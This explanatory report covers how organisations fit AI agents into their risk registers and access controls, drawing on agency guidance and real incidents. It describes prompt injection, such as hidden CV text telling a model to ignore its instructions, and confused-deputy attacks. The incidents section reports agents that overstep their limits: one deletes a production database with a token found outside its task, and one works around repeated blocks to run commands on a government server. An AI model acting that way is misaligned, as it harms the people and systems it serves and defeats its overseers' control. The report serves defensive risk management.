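# Fitting AI agents into an organisation's existing security and risk management, and limiting their access to sensitive data and critical systems

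## What are AI agents, risk registers and access rights?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to process invoices, sort customer requests, fix code and install software updates. This work requires access to email accounts, customer records, payment systems or servers, so whoever grants the access has to consider what happens if the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Organisations already use risk management to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it, and access control to decide which people and programs may use which systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from cyber security agencies in five countries, advised organisations in May 2026 to manage the risks of agents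 inside their existing security programme and never to give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems (systems whose failure or misuse would stop essential operations or cause serious harm).

### What an agent consists of

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A chatbot is little more than such a model. A person types something, the model answers, and the person decides what to do with the answer.

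An agent combines a model with tools, memory and credentials. Its tools are functions or services it can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment interface. Its memory carries information from one step, or one day, to the next. Its credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that prove to a system that the holder may use it. Ordinary software called a harness connects these parts to the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model that calls tools in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary. Nobody has written the steps in advance. The model produces a search request, the harness runs it and returns the results, the model requests particular emails, and the loop continues until the summary is saved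 to a file.

That last fact separates agents from older automation. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, illustrates the difference with one invoice workflow done three ways. An employee checks the invoice against the original order and the vendor's details, and asks someone before going ahead if anything looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed validation and payment rules very quickly, and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. The guide then adds a complication in which the subscription to a document-signing service that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse.

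| | Employee | Conventional software | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice arrives | Reviews and submits it | Matches it to the rules and processes it | Interprets it and uses approved tools to process it |
| The subscription is about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and escalates | Stops, because renewal is outside its rules | May infer that renewal helps the task, and try to pay |
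| What keeps the work within bounds | An approval policy tied to the job | The fixed rules | Authority limited to the task, plus an approval step independent of the agent |

The agent's attempt to pay can pass every individual check, because the organisation may allow payments to that vendor and the amount may be under the limit. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody assigned to the agent. OpenAI's test is whether the renewal is part of the agent's task, and a payment system that checks only vendors and amounts cannot apply that test.

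OpenAI's employee is somewhat idealised, since many real employees would renew the subscription and mention it later. Agents differ more clearly from conventional software. A security team can read a script and see everything it might do, but Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes many programs as it goes.

### How organisations manage security risk

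*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the basic terms of security risk, which are much older than AI agents. An asset is anything the organisation needs for its purposes, including data, devices, buildings and people. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a burglary, a flood or a typing error. A vulnerability is a condition that allows a threat to cause harm, such as an unpatched flaw in a program or an employee who is deceived by a persuasive caller. A security control is any measure that lowers the risk, whether technical, like encryption, or organisational, like a rule that two people must sign for large payments.

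A risk combines these into a scenario with a cause and a consequence. Quinn and colleagues consider "I'm worried about floods" useless because nobody can analyse it. A usable version is that a hurricane pushes a storm surge into the data centre, the water damages critical file servers, and the business loses revenue during the disruption.

Such stories go into a risk register, the organisation's list of known risks, each with an owner, a rating, a treatment and a review date. The rating usually rests on two estimates, how likely the event is and how bad it would be. Their product is the exposure:

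exposure = likelihood × impact

Quinn and colleagues fill in a register for an imaginary organisation. Four of its entries, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (malware that locks up data for ransom) makes financial systems unavailable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% | Mitigate: divide up the network, improve backups | $3.7 million |
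| Someone loses a portable workstation holding digital designs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% | Mitigate: encrypt disks, track devices, back up the designs | $275,000 |
| A natural disaster disrupts communications circuits | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% | Transfer: buy insurance | $125,000 |
| A thief takes a PC from the reception area | 0.75 | 0.1 | 7.5% | Accept | $0 |

(The ransomware figure should strictly be 81%.) The stolen PC is almost as likely as the lost workstation, yet the organisation spends nothing on it because the loss would hardly matter. Besides mitigating, transferring or accepting a risk, an organisation can avoid it by giving up the activity that causes it. The arithmetic doesn't make the estimates any more reliable than the people who supplied them, and many organisations write "high" or "low" instead of numbers. The register still lets an organisation see very different risks in one place, on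 the same scale, with a name beside each.

An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that its leaders have decided to accept, usually in broad terms. Managers turn that into narrower limits, called risk tolerance. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that it must not be down for more than five minutes during core hours. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, and it should be no greater than the level the leaders were aiming for. An organisation's security posture is the overall state of its defences and its readiness to detect and handle attacks.

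Risk management is a cycle. The organisation works out its circumstances, identifies risks, analyses them, ranks them, responds to them, monitors the results and repeats the process. A risk register entry that was accurate when written may be wrong a year later, after the system has gained new users or connections.

### How computers decide who may do what

Many controls limit access. When a computer system receives a request, it has to establish who or what is making it (authentication), and then whether that person or program is allowed to do what is requested (authorisation). A valid password settles only authentication. A credential may likewise get an agent into a system, but OpenAI warns that it is not permission for every action available there.

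*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives an early example of why the difference matters. An airline lets its reservation clerks make bookings, and cancel them for passengers whose names they can supply. Boarding staff can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline might withhold that right from the clerks so that a police request for a list goes to a manager at the right level. Both groups log in to the same system with valid passwords, but they have different roles. A role is a set of permissions that comes with a job rather than with a particular person.

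Programs need access as well. A nightly backup cannot use an employee's login, so administrators create a service account for it, an identity that belongs to software. Saltzer and Schroeder called any entity to which a system grants rights a "principal" and treated it as the unit of accountability. OpenAI recommends making each agent a non-human principal, with an identity separate from those of the staff it works for. Otherwise, when a record is deleted under an employee's name, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent deleted it.

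Least privilege, the rule for how much access to grant, also dates from the 1970s. It gives a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Jerome Saltzer wrote a version of the rule in 1974, in an article on Multics, an early operating system that many users shared. That version, which Seamons (2017) reproduces in course slides, covered programs and "privileged" users. A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to every user, who should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". Their main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine after someone has misused a privilege.

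Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its task keeps changing. A phone app has a more or less fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent that controls a web browser and is told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss problems. The agent needs no access to the user's GitLab account beyond opening that page and writing in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, which nobody could have listed before the user asked. By then the agent has also read text from the page, which strangers may have written.

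Saltzer and Schroeder's companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the user's rights may have changed in the meantime. Today's zero trust designs apply much the same idea to whole networks. They check every request and never trust one because of where it comes from, even if it comes from inside the office. The policy decision point is the service that decides whether to allow each request.

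### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A well-known weakness of access checks is that a program can pass them while acting for a person who would have failed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened with a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the engineers had given it the right to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

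Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to keep them apart. No single line of code was at fault. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

Agents are unusually easy to confuse in this way because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI model reads, so that the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection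 and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop this by marking the form's contents as data, which the database will then never execute. They can't do the same with a language model, because instructions and data reach it as one stream of text, and it predicts what comes next from all of it.

Filters and special training can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent it completely. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

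In one scenario invented by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an organisation sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and the contract archive, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had considered low-risk. Using carefully crafted requests, the attacker gets the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent doing procurement work, which delays detection.

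The agencies call this a confused deputy, and it closely resembles the Tymshare compiler case. They don't say what the crafted requests look like, but prompt injection is an obvious candidate. They note elsewhere in the guidance that tools can send instructions back to the model, and a vendor's email could carry such instructions too.

Only part of the scenario depends on AI, though. Excessive permissions, a single review at the start and unchecked trust between systems would be dangerous with any program. The language model adds an easy way for attackers to get in. If the agent had been able to read contracts but not change them, and every payment had needed a person's signature, the same crafted requests might have led to nothing worse than a leaked contract or a bad recommendation.

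### Managing the risk and limiting the access

An organisation that deploys an agent therefore has to manage the risk by adding the agent to its risk register, giving the entry an owner, choosing controls and deciding how much residual risk to accept. It also has to limit the agent's access by technical means, so that the limit holds even when the model goes wrong.

The tasks are connected through the formula for exposure, which combines likelihood and impact. An organisation cannot reduce the likelihood of a misled agent to zero, because prompt injection has no complete cure. It has far more control over the impact, because the agent's access largely determines how much harm can follow. (Security people call the harm that remains possible after the enforced controls the blast radius.) The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners slightly overstate this when they write that an agent's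 privileges "directly determine the level of risk". OpenAI's invoice agent could commit the company to a contract without exceeding its payment rights, and the agents that relied on the procurement agent could have passed on its errors without any extra access. Still, whoever grants an agent its credentials determines much of its risk rating before anyone records it in the register.

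## What do security agencies advise about agents, and why?

Six agencies published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build, sell or use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate led the work, with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two American agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

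The agencies open their guidance with three recommendations. An organisation should fit the risks of agents, and its measures against them, into its existing security model and risk posture. It should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It should also use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is the strictest recommendation and is hard to reconcile with other parts of the guidance. The agencies add that an organisation can sometimes do without an agent by simplifying or dropping a repetitive process of little value.

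### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. Privilege risks cover excessive access and poorly protected identities, and the agencies' example is the procurement agent that approved an attacker's payments. Stolen credentials can lead to the same result. If several agents share one long-lived key, a thief who steals it can act as any of them. Detection tools usually look for unusual behaviour, so they may miss requests that seem to come from a trusted agent.

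Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation puts the system together. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and stores the result, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. When an attacker takes over the scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions because the system does not check again. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

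A behaviour risk can arise without a break-in. Suppose an agent that installs security updates can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Even when nobody is trying to mislead it, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they cause restarts.

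Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. Several agents that plan, look things up and act for one another may keep passing an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some may then invent results that other agents accept as true. In this state, an agent may pick a malicious tool that returns instructions compromising a neighbouring agent. A misleading description can sway an agent towards a bad tool, and the agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

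Accountability risks appear after a mistake. For example, several agents might jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. If each agent handled only a small part of the work and the logs are fragmented, nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error, so nobody can say who should answer for it.

These scenarios show how things could go wrong, but not how often they do. They also overlap, since excessive access causes much of the harm in the first three categories. If the update agent had lacked access to the firewall logs, it could not have deleted them, whoever asked. But in the accountability example, every agent already works within a limited scope, and the organisation still can't explain the payment. To explain it, the organisation needs logs that an investigator can follow from one agent to the next.

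### AI security inside ordinary security

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security programme rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that an AI system is an IT system that runs on software and hardware and communicates over networks, so it faces many of the same threats as the organisation's other systems. AI risks also become harder to separate from other risks as organisations build AI into more of their work. The procurement attack, for instance, passed through a minor tool, a payment system and an audit log, and an organisation of any size will already have people looking after such things. Keeping agents in the existing programme lets those people use methods they know, such as layered defences and incident response, and gives leaders a single view of the risks.

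The same agencies concede that security tools for agents have gaps, that the relevant standards are immature, and that rules designed for people do not always work for software that acts on its own. Testing is particularly difficult because a small change of wording can alter a result, tests only partly reproduce the conditions an agent will meet in use, and models may behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies write that such limitations can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

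The agencies also doubt that checking components one by one is enough. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for identifying how interactions between parts can cause accidents, even when each part works as designed. Few corporate security teams are likely to have used it, so most would have to learn it even if they manage agents within their existing security programme.

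*Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, from the research firm Forrester, interprets the remarks on testing as an admission that general guidance has limits. (The Five Eyes are the five countries' intelligence alliance.) Forrester recommends its own framework, AEGIS, to address those limits, so it has an interest in finding them. *Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient.

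The advice from the Five Eyes agencies is mainly about who should manage the risk from agents and through what process. A company can follow the advice by entering its agents in its usual risk register and leaving them with its usual security team, and still need new tests and some new expertise. The advice would do harm if the team took "existing framework" to mean that its existing checklist was enough, and approved an agent as it would any other program.

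### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies open their guidance by stating that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". A few paragraphs later, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026) also noted the spread of agents into mission-critical environments when it announced the guidance. Its summary of the recommendations included the advice on existing frameworks and restricted access, but omitted the advice on low-risk tasks. The notice is short, but the omission suggests that CISA may not regard that advice as a firm rule.

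Other passages suggest that low-risk work is only the starting point. The agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions and recommend keeping high-risk agents apart from the rest, which implies that some organisations will use such agents. They also suggest widening an agent's access in stages, and their conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks. A&O Shearman's *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes both the restriction to low-risk work and the gradual approach. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* gives a stricter interpretation, that organisations should use agents only where strictly necessary.

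There is a good case for the strict reading. Prompt injection has no complete cure, and if tests can't show that an agent is secure, the organisation has little idea what likelihood to enter in its risk register. But it can still give the agent work in which a failure would do little harm. A small organisation can also follow the rule without hiring anyone who understands language models.

The agencies never define "low-risk", which is a problem because the harm an agent could do depends on its access at least as much as on its task. The update agent in one of their examples could destroy the evidence of an attack, and the email assistant in another, which can write to any inbox, could send fraudulent messages in anyone's name. A manager who looks only at the task may approve both agents in good faith, because installing software patches and helping with email sound routine.

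The rule is also of little help to a hospital or power company that already relies on an agent for something important. Switching the agent off overnight might interrupt the service the organisation wants to protect. A better first step is to list everything the agent can do. The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which works for agents already in service as well as for new ones. Administrators may find that some permissions are no longer needed and can be removed. For other actions, the agent can prepare the decision and leave a person to carry it out.

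Any high-risk work still given to an agent is an exception to the agencies' advice. The organisation should record it as one, with a senior owner, a review date and a tested way of keeping the service going without the agent. The agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature, and this matters most for such exceptions. If no leader will formally accept the remaining risk, the organisation should remove the agent's access for that work.

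### Advice from Singapore and China

The Singaporean and Chinese authorities also recommend least privilege and human approval for consequential actions. They differ from the Five Eyes agencies mostly on which work an agent may do.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out graded risk factors rather than restricting agents to low-risk uses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body that regulates and promotes the digital sector, revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA asks organisations to consider impact and likelihood separately, as they would in a risk register. Impact is higher if the agent can see sensitive data, change records rather than only read them, or take actions that are hard to undo. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and its exposure to outside content.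 By these factors, an agent that executes financial transactions is much riskier than one that summarises internal meetings, but IMDA rules out neither in advance.

IMDA describes an example of this grading in one of its case studies. Dayos, a software company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent in 45 days, cutting its licence costs by $121,000 a year. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

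| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

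Dayos treats password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which seems optimistic. Attackers have long pretended to be employees who forgot their passwords, and a second reset does not recover whatever the impostor copied in the meantime. Dayos has a reviewer audit a selection of tier 1 actions biweekly, which would probably be too late. It is also unclear how an "access request" in tier 1 differs from a change to permissions in tier 3, since granting access would normally involve changing permissions.

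The scores therefore depend on how well the scorer can think like an attacker. To help with this, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out the specific steps an attacker could take. It refers readers to a draft addendum on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The addendum covers taint tracing, in which an analyst maps the agent's workflows and follows untrusted data through them to see where it could end up. It also advises organisations to tailor privileges to each agent in a system.

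IMDA is stricter about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts as a personal assistant through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. According to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), use of OpenClaw has grown very rapidly since its release in November 2025. It came with limited security controls and permissive default settings. IMDA advises against using it "as-is" for mission-critical work, in which IMDA includes any system that processes payments or holds sensitive data. For an immature product, Singapore's advice is close to the Five Eyes rule, though "as-is" leaves room for a properly secured version.

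Chinese authorities reacted earlier to OpenClaw, which Chinese users call "the Lobster". On 11 March 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) summarised in English. The full Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), is more specific. Users should grant the agent only the permissions its task needs, never run it from an administrator account, and manually confirm before it deletes files, sends data or changes system settings.

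The list does not confine OpenClaw to low-risk work. For automated financial trading, the ministry's database recommends network isolation, human review and an emergency cut-out, but does not advise against using OpenClaw. The list also tells users not to let in untrusted documents, which an assistant that handles email can hardly avoid.

Industrial companies received a stricter warning. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) reports that a national research centre for industrial information security told them that they should not, in principle, give OpenClaw system-level permissions, and should never connect it directly to an industrial control network. A company that really needs to grant system-level permissions should first assess and approve them, then limit them strictly and monitor the agent throughout. A default ban with a procedure for exceptions is more useful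 to an organisation with critical systems than simply telling it to stick to low-risk tasks.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, or 中国人工智能产业发展联盟 (2026), followed in April with a longer guide to OpenClaw and similar agents. Staff from a state research academy and from companies including Tencent, Baidu and Huawei wrote it. Like IMDA, they grade risk by whether the agent only assists staff, serves the public or takes part in business decisions, and by how much error the work can tolerate. They give unusually practical advice on upkeep, recommending that organisations review permissions monthly or quarterly and remove idle accounts and unused plug-ins. When organisations retire an agent, they should cancel its keys and then try them to confirm they no longer work.

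The alliance reports that pilots are already under way in finance, manufacturing and government, and its guide contains no equivalent of the low-risk rule. It also notes that China's leading AI and cloud companies offer hosted versions of OpenClaw. Advice from that industry was unlikely to discourage customers from using agents for valuable work, but the practical recommendations are no worse for that.

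### Which rules are binding?

None of the advice described so far is legally binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners "strongly recommend" their measures and accept no liability for the results. IMDA offers a model framework, and the Chinese ministry's database issued its list as suggestions. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three Chinese authorities published national guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* treats the guidelines as a significant change in Chinese policy, though they are a policy framework rather than a statute.

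The advice closest to an outright ban applies to the Chinese state itself. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, which relies on a Bloomberg report, reports that the central government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Although the headline calls this a ban, the article describes it as a warning.

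Many of the binding duties on organisations that use agents come from laws that don't mention agents. These laws apply because of the data an agent handles or the sector it works in. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. That duty covers an agent that reads customer records just as it covers a database.

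Financial firms in the EU face a more specific requirement under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They must limit access to their information and systems to what legitimate and approved functions require, which is close to a legal duty of least privilege. A bank can still use agents for high-risk work under the Act, but it would have trouble showing that it had complied if it gave an agent unrestricted access to its payment systems.

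ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority has warned organisations not to deploy experimental agents such as OpenClaw in systems that handle sensitive data. The warning creates no new duty, but the Authority enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands, and its warning can indicate how it might apply that law. A Dutch company that ignored the warning would therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a technical one.

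The EU also has an AI Act, but many of its requirements apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which depends largely on what the system is for. Recruitment is one of the listed uses, so an agent that screens job applicants may fall under those requirements when an agent that matches invoices does not, even if the invoice agent has far more dangerous access.

The law firm Reed Smith warns multinational companies that deploying agents in China may expose them to risks under existing laws. The industry alliance lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the laws that already form part of the country's system for governing agents. In its voluntary guidance, the alliance recommends keeping important logs for at least six months, which is also the minimum that the Cybersecurity Law sets for network logs.

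American companies may face security requirements through their government contracts. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists US government procurement requirements among the growing demands on users of agents, and the law firm advises companies to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Voluntary guidance can also matter in court or before a regulator. If a law requires "appropriate" security, the court or regulator has to decide after a breach what would have been appropriate, and would naturally consult the national security agency's published advice.

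## What has happened when agents had more access than their task needed?

The Five Eyes agencies illustrated their advice with invented scenarios, several of which feature an attacker or a malicious employee. In four real incidents between December 2025 and August 2026, an agent working on an ordinary task took a harmful step that nothing prevented. As far as the public accounts show, nobody had tricked any of the agents.

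### PocketOS

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), it was using Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

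The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, on Railway. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent then searched for a token that would let it delete the volume, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses a customer can attach to a site), but it could also be used to delete production volumes, which held live customer data. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the recent backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

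*PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, a short notice on thevergenews.pages.dev, adds that the company hadn't realised the token the agent used allowed this. If the company had listed the agent's permissions beforehand, it would therefore have left out the ability to delete the database.

When an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, described the loss of the intervening months of data as permanent, but Railway recovered the data after two days. Its chief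 executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's post about the deletion was by then on its way to 4.5 million views, and a customer whose complaint drew less attention might have waited longer.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had checked neither the volume's identifier nor Railway's documentation. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and may produce one that is merely plausible. The reply is more useful for quoting a rule in the agent's instructions, which prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the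 user asked for them. Read literally, that rule did not cover a command to a cloud provider. Better wording might have made the deletion less likely, but Railway's servers would still have carried out the command if the agent had sent it.

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and called for stricter confirmations, tokens with a limited scope and proper backups. Many commenters thought Crane was at least as much to blame, for giving an agent critical work. Whoever was at fault, a token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Even if the agent had made the same guess, opened the same file and sent the same command, Railway would have refused it. A confirmation step is less certain to work unless a person has to give the confirmation, because an agent that can send a deletion command can often confirm it too. Separate backups would have reduced the loss, but the database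 would still have gone down.

Almost everything known about the case comes from Crane, whose company suffered the loss, and from the agent's reply to Crane. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case in a public monitor of AI incidents as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but that entry is an AI-written summary and adds no independent evidence.

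### Amazon's Cost Explorer

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees said the company treated such tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although they normally would. The employees also said this was one of at least two recent disruptions involving AI tools.

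Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. Someone had set up a role incorrectly, and Amazon argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. Amazon still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

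The two accounts contradict each other about the second event, and no public evidence settles which is right. They also describe the December interruption very differently, with Amazon calling it "brief" but giving no duration. Their explanations of its cause are mostly compatible, though. The newspaper's sources said Kiro caused the interruption by choosing to delete the environment, while Amazon explained why that action was possible. The interruption apparently required both a bad choice by the agent and a misconfigured role that allowed it. Amazon denies that AI was to blame, but its rebuttal does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

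Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access role could have done the same damage, but an engineer would have been less likely to do it. Most engineers would hesitate or ask a colleague before deleting a live system to fix a fault, and a conventional script would delete it only if someone had written that step. A role that caused no trouble for years while engineers used it may therefore need a new likelihood rating in the risk register once an agent can use it too.

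A separate role for the agent, without the right to delete a production environment, would have prevented the interruption. Amazon's remedy, peer review, would probably also have worked if the reviewer understood what the agent was about to do. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, but its diagnosis is still useful because both remedies are access controls. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge what they saw or what interests they had.

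### The Medicare portal

At PocketOS and AWS, the agent damaged systems that the organisation using it owned or paid for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government server without the government's permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

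The server ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), anyone could request a report there without logging in. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the first official account in *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to use the internet to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and ended up in parts of the portal that were not public.

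In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that gave more detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then succeeded on the Medicare portal. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the model had worked out how to send commands through the page where the public requests reports, and that the server had executed them. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

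The test file had been disputed. Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to the server. OpenAI's first public statement mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Novaknown considered the allegation poorly supported. In its email, OpenAI confirmed that the agent had written at least one file. It also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. Albanese also said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network. Much of the detail about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI, which operated it.

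The direct damage was therefore small, but both sides were slow to respond. The dates below are in Australian eastern time and come from Information Age, except those for Albanese's announcement and the first contact on 22 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the Guardian for the date of first contact.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
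| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw with help from its penetration testers |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
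| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

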